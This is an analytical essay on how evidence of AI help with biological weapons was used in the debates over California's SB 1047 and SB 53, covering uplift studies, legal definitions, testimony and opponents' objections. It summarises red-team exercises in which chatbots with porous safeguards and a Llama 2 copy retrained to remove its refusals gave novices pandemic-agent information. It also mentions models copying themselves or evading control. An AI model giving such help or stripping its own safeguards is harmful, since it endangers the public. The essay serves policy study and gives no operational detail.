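# Evidence of AI help with biological weapons in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 debates

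## The two bills, their definitions of harm, and the meaning of uplift

The California legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53, two bills on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in 2024 and 2025 respectively. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. Both bills applied to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and both assumed that such a model could materially help someone cause death or damage on a very large scale. Biological weapons were a leading example in each.

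Both bills present catastrophic harm from AI as a possibility. According to the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refer to "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including biological attacks. Neither set of findings states that any model then on the market could do such a thing. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the premises on which supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed, starting with whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk at all.

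In January 2024, weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published experiments on AI and biological attacks. RAND ran a red-team study, in which people play the attacker to test what attackers could do, and OpenAI tested its GPT-4 model. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

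| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI publish their studies |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April 2024 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill |
| 18 June 2024 | An Assembly committee proposes to rewrite the bill's definition of harm |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Both houses pass SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
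| June 2025 | A working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report |
| 12–13 September 2025 | Both houses pass SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The veto date comes from *SB 1047* (2024), a page on the bill by the news organisation CalMatters. *CA SB53* (2025), a bill history on the tracking site LegiScan, lists SB 53's final votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

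### Uplift, and how a study measures it

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Uplift studies use a few special terms, and a harmless example can explain most of them.

Suppose forty people who have never repaired a bicycle each get an hour to fix a broken gear. Twenty, the baseline group, may search the internet but not use a chatbot. The other twenty may use both. If 8 people in the baseline group and 11 in the chatbot group succeed, the success rates are 40% and 55%, and the uplift is the difference, 15 percentage points.

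The measured uplift depends on the baseline. If the first group had had no internet, perhaps only 2 of the twenty would have managed the repair, and the same chatbot group would show an uplift of 45 points, though a search engine could have supplied most of it. This is why the debate over AI and weapons so often comes back to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow. Uplift in a trial is only part of marginal risk. How many more bicycles get repaired in a town also depends on how many people try and whether the shop has the right part in stock, which the trial doesn't measure.

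The 15-point gap could also be due to chance, since groups of twenty often produce gaps of that size by luck alone. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between runs of the experiment, is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20), or about 16 points. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a chatbot that lowers success by 16 points to one that raises it by 46. Because that range includes zero, the researchers would report a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. This would not show that the chatbot is useless, because the data are also compatible with one that more than doubles the success rate.

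Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot's true benefit were 15 points, an experiment with two groups of twenty would detect it about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five, a common target, would require roughly 170 people in each group. The weight given to a null result should therefore depend on the study's power, and a null result from forty people mainly rules out very large effects.

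### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

The first test in SB 1047 closely resembles the design of such a trial. The central term in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, was "hazardous capability". A model had one if somebody could use it to enable any of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning a model above the bill's size threshold. The first was mass casualties from the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, meaning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. The others were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. The test was still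 in place in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the bill for its hearing.

"Significantly more difficult without access" is a marginal-risk test. It compares how difficult the harm would be to cause with the model and without it, and requires a significant difference. An obvious way to gather evidence on this is an experiment comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

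Under the early text of SB 1047, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", either before training or afterwards on the basis of capability tests. The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This required a margin for safety and had to account for what outside experts could get from the model by modifying it after training. A developer relying on a small study with a null result would have had a weak case, because such a study may be unable to rule out an uplift as large as 46 points. The case would have been weaker still if the study had tested only the model as sold, with its safeguards on.

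In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed to drop the "significantly more difficult" test. The committee's staff thought it too broad, giving the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's maker might escape the bill because he could just as easily have used a knife himself. Wiener and the bill's sponsors had told the committee that they meant only to exclude information that a model could provide but that anyone could easily find elsewhere, for instance online. The amendments therefore adopted the single term "critical harm" and excluded harms that came from a model's information "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

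The committee called its own solution imperfect because it would let advanced AI inherit some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post, and because it did not account for online information that had itself come from another advanced AI. The same amendments removed what was by then called the "limited duty exemption", which let developers exempt themselves from the bill by certification. From June onwards, a developer could no longer use evidence of low uplift to avoid the duty to write a safety plan and test the model. That evidence still mattered in deciding whether there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which determined whether the developer could release the model.

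By the time both houses passed the bill in late August, the drafters had tightened the exclusion again. The enrolled text, which went to the governor, covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a modified copy of one, and the CBRN item kept its February wording. Information no longer counted against a model if it was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from "sources other than a covered model". Another clause excluded harms not caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The definitions set no number for "mass casualties", and the $500 million figure applied only to the cyber and autonomous-conduct items.

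Adding the *ordinary person* shrank the pool of information that a developer could dismiss as already available, because specialists can find and understand much that the public cannot. A commenter on the *Guide to SB 1047*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, called the standard "a pretty low bar, since an ordinary person isn't good at writing viruses". The remark seems to be about computer viruses, but it also applies to biological ones, because a model can give an ordinary person information they could not have found, even if none of it is new to science.

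Supporters of the bill also understood the exclusion as a marginal-risk test. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned and undated explainer that appears to be a supporter's work, says the bill "only includes marginal risks" and leaves out weapons recipes that are "easily googleable". It interprets the clause about the developer's own acts to mean that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", that is, whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. If this reading is right, that clause kept some of the February test in the August text.

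Still, an uplift study has to be read differently under the two tests, because the February test was about how difficult the harm was to cause and the later one was about information. Suppose every fact a model supplies is somewhere on the internet, but the model gathers the facts in minutes, explains them and corrects the user's mistakes. If that made the harm significantly easier to cause, the model had a hazardous capability under the February test. Under the later test, its developer could argue that all the information was public, and an opponent could reply that an ordinary person could not "reasonably" have put it together. It is hard to say which argument a court would have accepted. A trial in which people performed better with the model would support the reply, but it would not settle the legal question, since the model might have helped them only by saving time.

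Both tests compared a covered model with a world that lacked covered models but could still contain other AI. GPT-4 fell below the size threshold, so on a literal reading it belonged to the baseline, together with search engines and libraries. The January 2024 studies instead used the internet alone as the baseline. They were relevant to the bill because they showed what a chatbot of that generation added to a search engine, but the bill compared a future, larger model with everything available before it.

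### "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53

The corresponding term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk", which means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the last days of the session, shortens the casualty threshold in its synopsis to more than 50 deaths, but the statute also counts serious injuries.

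An incident of that scale counts only if the model does one of three things. It must (1) provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, (2) without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, or (3) evade the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level" introduces a standard that SB 1047 did not have. Uplift depends on how a person would have done without the model, whereas expert-level assistance seems to mean help as good as an expert's, regardless of what the person could have done alone. A trial with an internet-only baseline does not quite measure this. It would need a third group whose members could consult a human expert, to show how close the people with the model came to them. A model could produce a large uplift among novices, people without specialist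 training, and still help them much less than an expert would.

The relative test returns in SB 53's exclusions. The law leaves out risks from information that the public can get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", unless the other source is a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. According to the committee's analysis, this exclusion was one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns after the committee first passed it in July 2025. The new wording addresses some problems with the 2024 version. Scattered facts that a model has assembled into a coherent explanation are arguably not available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Because no foundation model of any size counts as a public source, the baseline no longer includes older chatbots. In this respect, the enacted law fits the design of the RAND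 and OpenAI studies better than SB 1047 did.

### The compute threshold

Both bills applied these definitions only to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take a little under four months to do that many. Kohler traces the thresholds in SB 1047 to President Biden's executive order on AI.

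The compute threshold measures how much computation goes into training a model and serves as a stand-in for the model's abilities, which nobody can measure before training. The drafters of SB 1047 changed the accompanying criteria several times. The February 2024 text also covered models that could be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as models above the threshold. The enrolled text dropped this clause and added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. It also treated a covered model as a new covered model if someone trained it further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. SB 53 has no cost test for a frontier model, although its heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It adds up the original training run and all later training by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold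 by splitting the work into stages.

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, and described SB 1047 as a bill about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Its staff acknowledged that models at 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might eventually be capable of critical harm, and that models at 10^26 might be harmless. For that reason the amendments let a state body revise the threshold from 2027. The staff also considered whether the best-known model of the day, which OpenAI had used in its January study, could cause a critical harm, and answered, "Possible, but unlikely."

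## The case that the evidence of biological risk justified a law

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly agreed with the Assembly committee's staff that the models of 2024 were unlikely to cause a critical harm, but they based their case on future models. In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2024 hearing, Wiener wrote that safety testing suggested that current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but "display warning signs" that substantially larger ones may have them.

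### Warning signs

Wiener argued from the link between a model's size and its abilities. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing power used to train them, and performance on any single task tends to rise too, though less predictably. A model above the bill's threshold would be about ten times larger than any yet tested. Because nobody could rule out in advance that such a model would have hazardous capabilities, Wiener concluded that developers should test for them before release.

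This argument needs only serious uncertainty about the risk, because it concludes that developers should have to look for it. Wiener told an Assembly hearing in June that developers would be looking for "a concrete risk" and not a remote or theoretical one, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). On this view, the law would itself produce the missing evidence.

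But the bill also went beyond requiring tests. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and under the April version a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Supporters could reply that those provisions mattered only once a developer had found a danger or neglected its duties, so they did not have to be justified by uncertainty about the risk.

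Wiener credited the warning signs to developers and "independent technical auditors" without naming any. The April analysis's closest thing to a source is a letter from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. The letter quotes METR, a Berkeley non-profit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR's researchers had written that developers of more capable systems now needed to check whether those systems could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to". Wiener also brought METR's policy director, Chris Painter, to the June hearing to answer technical questions.

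This is weak evidence of biological risk. A model needs different abilities to copy itself to another computer than to coach a novice through laboratory work, and progress on one tells us little about the other. METR also reported the loss of a reassurance, which is weaker than a sign of danger. The finding supports Wiener's call for testing quite well, but it gives no particular reason to expect the tests to find a biological hazard.

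Supporters didn't always keep to Wiener's careful version. Ari Kagan, who testified in June for another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, named "another global pandemic" among the risks "that current models do not pose but the next generation may". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that generative AI "is capable of" catastrophes such as designing and deploying biological weapons, though the quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase and may have dropped a "could". The January 2024 experiments bore directly on claims about existing models but only indirectly on claims about the next generation.

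### The argument against waiting

Staff on both committees argued against waiting to see what the next generation of models could do, citing a passage from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a March 2024 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre argued that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that nobody can easily predict what a new system will do on a specific task, and that models spread quickly once they exist. He concluded that a government that waits for concrete harm will "almost certainly" regulate too late.

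The argument is stronger for biological weapons than for most other risks from AI. Fraud or discrimination by software would probably show up first as many small cases that a legislature could learn from, but the first clear case of AI help with a biological attack might be a mass-casualty event. Kagan similarly told the Assembly committee that California should not wait for an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island.

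At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what the harm was in waiting until the risks were known. He cited data privacy and social media, where he said legislators had held back at the industry's urging until the damage was done. These examples show that legislatures tend to act late. But the harms of social media built up in public over years, so lawmakers could have acted on evidence they already had. Biological risk has no such gradual record, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Wiener's examples are therefore a better argument against waiting for harm than against waiting a year for better experiments.

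Supporters could argue that laws take time to work. Under the June amendments, mandatory outside audits would have begun only in 2028. If legislators had started drafting after the first worrying experiment, the audits might have begun several model generations late.

Scharre's argument is in some tension with the warning signs. If nobody can predict a new system's abilities on a specific task, then hints from smaller models are a poor guide to whether a larger one will help with biology. Consultants for the Assembly Judiciary Committee also stressed unpredictability in July, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. Unpredictability alone is a reason to test large models for every danger, and the warning signs make biology, especially in the next generation of models, more urgent than the others.

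A rough calculation shows how small a reduction in risk could justify the bill. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and safeguards add $5 million to the cost of a $100 million model. If the harm would cost $500 million, the figure the bill used for cyberattacks, the requirement breaks even when it lowers the chance of that harm by one percentage point per model. If an attack killed a thousand people and each death is valued at $10 million, the harm comes to $10 billion, and the requirement breaks even with a reduction of one in two thousand. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers could not show that the risk was smaller than that.

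This helps explain why weak evidence did not much trouble supporters, but it also exposes the difficulty in their position. The same calculation would justify precautions against nearly any large enough catastrophe, as long as one assumes that it has a small probability and that the precautions work. Neither committee had an estimate of that probability. Opponents thought the bill's costs would go far beyond testing, because fear of liability would discourage companies from building and releasing models at all.

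### What the supporters cited

The committees' analyses collected most of the material that supporters relied on. Open letters come first and take up the most space. In March 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories mentioned pandemics as a comparison and didn't say that AI might cause one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with a third letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which it attributed to current and former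 OpenAI employees. The paragraphs it quoted concern inequality, misinformation and autonomous systems that escape control.

The material most relevant to biology came from companies. The Senate staff quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. Outside experts had looked, among other things, for information that could help with the spread of "conventional and unconventional weapons". In the quoted passage, Altman says OpenAI developed ways to reduce the risks, but he does not say what the experts found or how much the model had helped them. The staff also listed the voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included testing for biosecurity risks. At the June hearing, Wiener and Kagan also cited similar promises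 that companies had made in Seoul a few weeks earlier.

| Kind of evidence | What supporters or committee staff cited | Bearing on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled study | None | None |
| Uncontrolled exercise | METR's early tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Indirect: autonomous copying and catastrophic harm in general |
| Testimony | Altman to the US Senate, May 2023 | Experts tested GPT-4 for weapons information; no results in the quoted passage |
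| Open letter | Pause letter, extinction statement, *A Right to Warn* | Pandemics as a comparison only |
| Company statement | White House and Seoul commitments | The White House promises cover biosecurity testing |
| Think-tank report | Scharre on the timing of regulation | A general argument about AI |
| Expert endorsement | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | General warnings about powerful AI |

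Both committees met after RAND and OpenAI had published their controlled comparisons, yet neither the studies nor the word "uplift" appears in the Senate committee's 38 pages or the Assembly committee's 36. Wiener and the sponsors' two witnesses did not mention the studies in their opening testimony in June. The opponents whose letters the committees excerpted did not cite them either, although a null result would have helped their case.

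It is slightly odd that supporters did not cite the two studies. Wiener had already conceded that current models lacked hazardous capabilities, which would lead one to expect the finding that the chatbots of 2023 gave no significant advantage. Supporters could also have presented the studies as examples of the testing that the bill would require. But citing them would have raised the question of why a null result should count as a warning sign.

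Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had written that SB 1047 made developers guard against "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The Senate staff replied that this contradicted the public statements of industry leaders and leading academics, and quoted the extinction statement again. The reply fairly answers the charge that only cranks were worried, but it does not show whether those leaders and academics had evidence about biological weapons.

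### The biological claims of 2023

Some of them did have limited evidence. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, testified before the same US Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman ten weeks earlier. He said that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study how language models might contribute to the misuse of biology. According to Amodei, some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in textbooks, and the models of the day could supply part of it, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

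This is the warning-signs argument applied to biology, with both a mechanism and a date. Amodei used search engines and textbooks as the baseline, but the comparison rested on the judgement of the experts who questioned the model, and Anthropic did not publish results that outsiders could check. The forecast also depended on progress on the easier steps carrying over to the harder ones. Amodei ran a company that sold such models, which gave him both inside knowledge and a commercial interest.

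*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice and colleagues, describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that drew attention in the same summer. Students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate agents and gave advice on planning, acquisition and laboratory work. The exercise showed that safeguards at the time were porous and that a novice could quickly get answers that looked relevant.

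Soice and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who both worked on the classroom study, also worked on a second exercise, which Anjali Gopal and colleagues reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). It used Llama 2, a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, Meta had released for anyone to download. Participants put openly malicious questions to the original model and to a copy retrained to remove its safeguards. The original usually refused, but the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

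Neither exercise had an internet-only group, so neither could measure uplift. Gopal and colleagues compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them, which shows how much protection the safeguards offer but not how dangerous the model was without them. Neither team asked participants to do any laboratory work, so the results cover only the information participants could get.

Unlike the others, the Llama 2 exercise still supports SB 1047's requirement that developers take later modifications into account, whatever the size of the biological risk. Developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and the participants' experience with the altered copy showed that refusals in the original offer little assurance about how people will use the model afterwards. This also supports Scharre's point about how quickly models spread.

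Neither committee's staff cited the MIT class, the Llama 2 exercise or Amodei's testimony. The Senate staff named Amodei only as a signer of the extinction statement. So the analyses legislators had in April and June included the general warnings, but not the specific biological claims behind some of them or the controlled studies that had since tested such claims.

### Endorsements

Hinton and Bengio, the bill's best-known supporters, are computer scientists who won the Turing Award, their field's highest honour, for work on the methods behind today's AI. Senate staff quoted Hinton as saying that nobody forty years earlier, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the risks "very real" and the bill "very sensible". Bengio wrote that sufficiently capable systems can endanger democracy and the public, and that developers should test them. Neither mentioned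 biology in the remarks quoted.

Two of the bill's endorsers came from national security. In August 2024 Wiener replied to a letter in which OpenAI opposed the bill, partly on national-security grounds. In the copy of his reply on the Longterm Wiki, he names John Shanahan, a lieutenant general in the US Air Force, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense whose post covered nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Wiener offered their support as proof that testing for catastrophic harm would strengthen national security. He was answering an objection about who should regulate AI and how the bill might harm the country, so their support did not come with a finding about what AI models could do.

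An endorsement is evidence that an informed person favours the bill, but how much it reveals about biological risk depends on that person's expertise. Hinton and Bengio can speak with authority on whether larger models will be more capable. Weber's former post gave him reason to know what obstacles a would-be attacker faces in making a working weapon. The disputed question is whether a model's help would remove an obstacle that actually stops people, which involves both fields. Uplift studies are meant to answer it, and a career in either field is only a partial substitute for such a study.

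It is also hard to infer from people's support for a bill how likely they think an attack is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at one in a thousand may support a testing law because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at one in ten may oppose the same law as badly drafted. The endorsements are also not independent of the letters. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. A legislator who counted the statement, the co-sponsor's letter and the two endorsements as four pieces of evidence would have counted some of the same opinions twice. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill.

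The press releases from Wiener's office at the end of the session lacked the caution of his April statement. After the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* began by describing safeguards against the use of AI to "develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons". His office used the same sentence in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* after the Senate's final vote of 29 to 9.

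The debate on SB 53 also included appeals to expert opinion. In July 2025 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a frontier model could help cure disease or "design the next pandemic". In September they described SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent harms that "many experts have warned of".

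## The case that the evidence was too weak to legislate on

Opponents of SB 1047 answered the expert warnings by asking for evidence. The most direct was Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024, three weeks before the bill's final votes. She told him there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which were already causing problems in Californian communities (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

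Lofgren said she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", but she objected that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical risks and relied on testing methods that scientists had barely begun to develop. She urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

### The paper in Lofgren's footnote

Lofgren's footnote to the claim cites a single paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024). It examines the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and modify, compared with closed models, web search and other existing technology. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, but a few worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with a stake in open models.

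The authors proposed six steps for assessing any misuse of such a model:

1. Identify the threat, including how the attack would work, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens or could happen without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences.
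5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper used biology to show why the baseline matters. In an exercise with Llama 2, Gopal and colleagues had found that an open model could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers had pointed out that such information is already on the public internet. Both can be true, and someone who considers only one will misjudge the risk.

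Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published analyses, one for each kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. For biology, they checked the Llama 2 exercise. They judged that it identified a threat and at least partly addressed existing defences, but lacked the other four steps, including evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

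Under this framework, the paper judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, but considerable for sexual images altered to depict real people without their consent. Open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a specific person, and there were real victims. Lofgren listed nonconsensual deepfakes among the demonstrable harms that she said SB 1047 ignored, so her contrast between proven and hypothetical harms has a basis in the paper.

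Still, the paper does not show that the biological risk was small. It found that research on several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models, which means the research could not show that the risk was low either. The paper also predicted that the risk would change as models improved, and warned that its method could not account for dangers nobody yet understood. Lofgren described the state of the research accurately, but a legislator who took her sentence to mean that the danger was minor would have gone beyond her source.

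On policy, the paper is closer to her position. It recommended that governments fund independent research first. Further intervention could follow if that research reduced the uncertainty and showed a marginal risk large enough to worry about. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the law to require testing before that evidence existed, because they expected the tests to produce it. More studies of the models available in 2024 could not have settled which should come first, because that depended on whether one thought it worse to burden developers over a danger that turned out to be imaginary or to wait too long over a real one.

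### What Wiener offered in reply

Wiener replied on 11 August that the risks were "well-documented" and that the developers of the most advanced models acknowledged them. On biological weapons, he cited press reports, company documents and federal guidance.

Only one item was about what existing models could do. Citing a Bloomberg article from 2 August, Wiener wrote that national security experts had shown that models were fast approaching a dangerous level of ability in building biological weapons. He then quoted an unnamed "leading expert" who had tested a model intensively and said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". This opinion about the pace of improvement is relevant to Wiener's argument that current models showed warning signs, since a tool that improves so much in a year may soon improve further. But it does not show how much better someone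 would do with the tool than with a search engine.

Wiener did name one expert, Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had worked on the classroom exercise and the Llama 2 study. According to Wiener, Esvelt expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens, and said that "today we cannot defend against those things". The first claim is a forecast, and the second is a judgement about society's defences that would apply whether or not AI designed the pathogen. Esvelt's exercises had come closer to examining whether AI could help a novice obtain a known pathogen, which is a different ability from designing a new one.

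Wiener cited Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony for Anthropic, including its expert judgements and forecast. This was the only formal testimony Wiener offered on biological weapons. For OpenAI, he cited the GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, which reported the company's safety tests. He claimed only that OpenAI had identified CBRN capabilities as a "potential threat", and he left out OpenAI's January 2024 experiment.

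In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published a guide to the risks of generative AI. Wiener noted that it listed CBRN risk as an area of concern and recommended thorough testing. Such a guide identifies what developers should look for, which supports a duty to test but doesn't show what the tests would find. The same applies to President Biden's executive order, which Wiener said had addressed the same types of risk.

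Wiener called all this "substantial evidence". It shows that people with inside knowledge were worried and at least one of them thought the tools were improving quickly. None of the items he listed compared people using a model with people using only the internet, so his reply did not refute Lofgren's claim. He could still argue that the bill itself would produce the evidence, but Lofgren could reasonably ask for more than expert concern before a state imposed penalties.

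Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, made a bolder claim about existing models in *Setting the Record Straight*, its reply to members of Congress. Gandhi wrote that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons" and that critical harms were therefore "no longer purely hypothetical", but did not say what help the systems had given beyond what a library or search engine offers.

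### Whether anyone could test for the danger

Lofgren also complained to Wiener that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance NIST had yet to write.

On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto the bill, warning of unnecessary risks to the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit," Government Technology reported. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa.

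Four days later, two of them wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the amendments an Assembly committee had just made but still found "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". They called AI safety an unsolved technical challenge and said researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions.

Others made the same complaint. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener on 2 August that AI safety lacked standard metrics, which would make the bill's mandatory audits hard for both auditors and companies. According to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, AI researchers from several University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement objecting to the "unscientific nature of AI risk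 forecasting".

Supporters had a partial answer. Gandhi pointed out that NIST had released detailed guidance in July and that the bill did not require developers to follow it. Wiener conceded that the guidance was still a draft, but argued that the leading companies had already promised to run such tests and that a legislature that waited for fully settled standards would never act.

The poor state of testing was a good argument against the bill's penalties. A company that faces a penalty for releasing a model with an unreasonable risk should be able to find out beforehand what a court will count as one. It is a much weaker argument about the danger itself, and it works partly against the opponents, because a shortage of positive findings is less reassuring if nobody has a reliable test for dangerous biological abilities. Lofgren gave the shortage of evidence and the poor state of testing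 as two reasons for delay, but poor testing could partly explain the shortage of evidence.

Lofgren and Eshoo also disputed the idea that larger models might acquire abilities without warning. They wrote that the statistical analysis in a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities, which are abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow. If abilities in fact grow smoothly, dangerous ones are less likely to appear unexpectedly, which weakens one argument for testing every large model for every danger. But smooth growth also makes small models a better guide to larger ones, which would strengthen Wiener's argument from warning signs.

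### Controls on weapons instead of models

Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, instead wanted "federal rules to control physical tools" that an attacker would need, and said that robust controls already covered many of the physical threats. They doubted that the bill would stop anyone, since a developer in another state could release a modified model that Californians would download. Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models. That would have included the large developers, but probably not someone who altered one of their models and posted it online.

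The argument for physical controls can hold even if models provide some uplift. A chatbot might save an attacker a month of reading at the planning stage but have little effect on the chance of an attack if the attacker still can't obtain the materials or carry out the laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues similarly wrote that access to information might not be a major barrier and that stronger interventions might lie further downstream. The argument fails if a model also helps with the later stages, for instance by coaching someone through practical problems. Opponents offered no evidence on whether models do this.

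The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that OpenAI also preferred federal action on CBRN risks. That preference is about which government should act, and someone could share it while believing the risk is high.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit" because federal statutes already prohibit the creation of biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The firm was estimating what a new law would add to existing law. It did not discuss marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to existing tools. The firm's estimate is doubtful for this crime, since someone planning mass murder has probably already accepted the risk of prison, and criminal law does not require developers to test anything.

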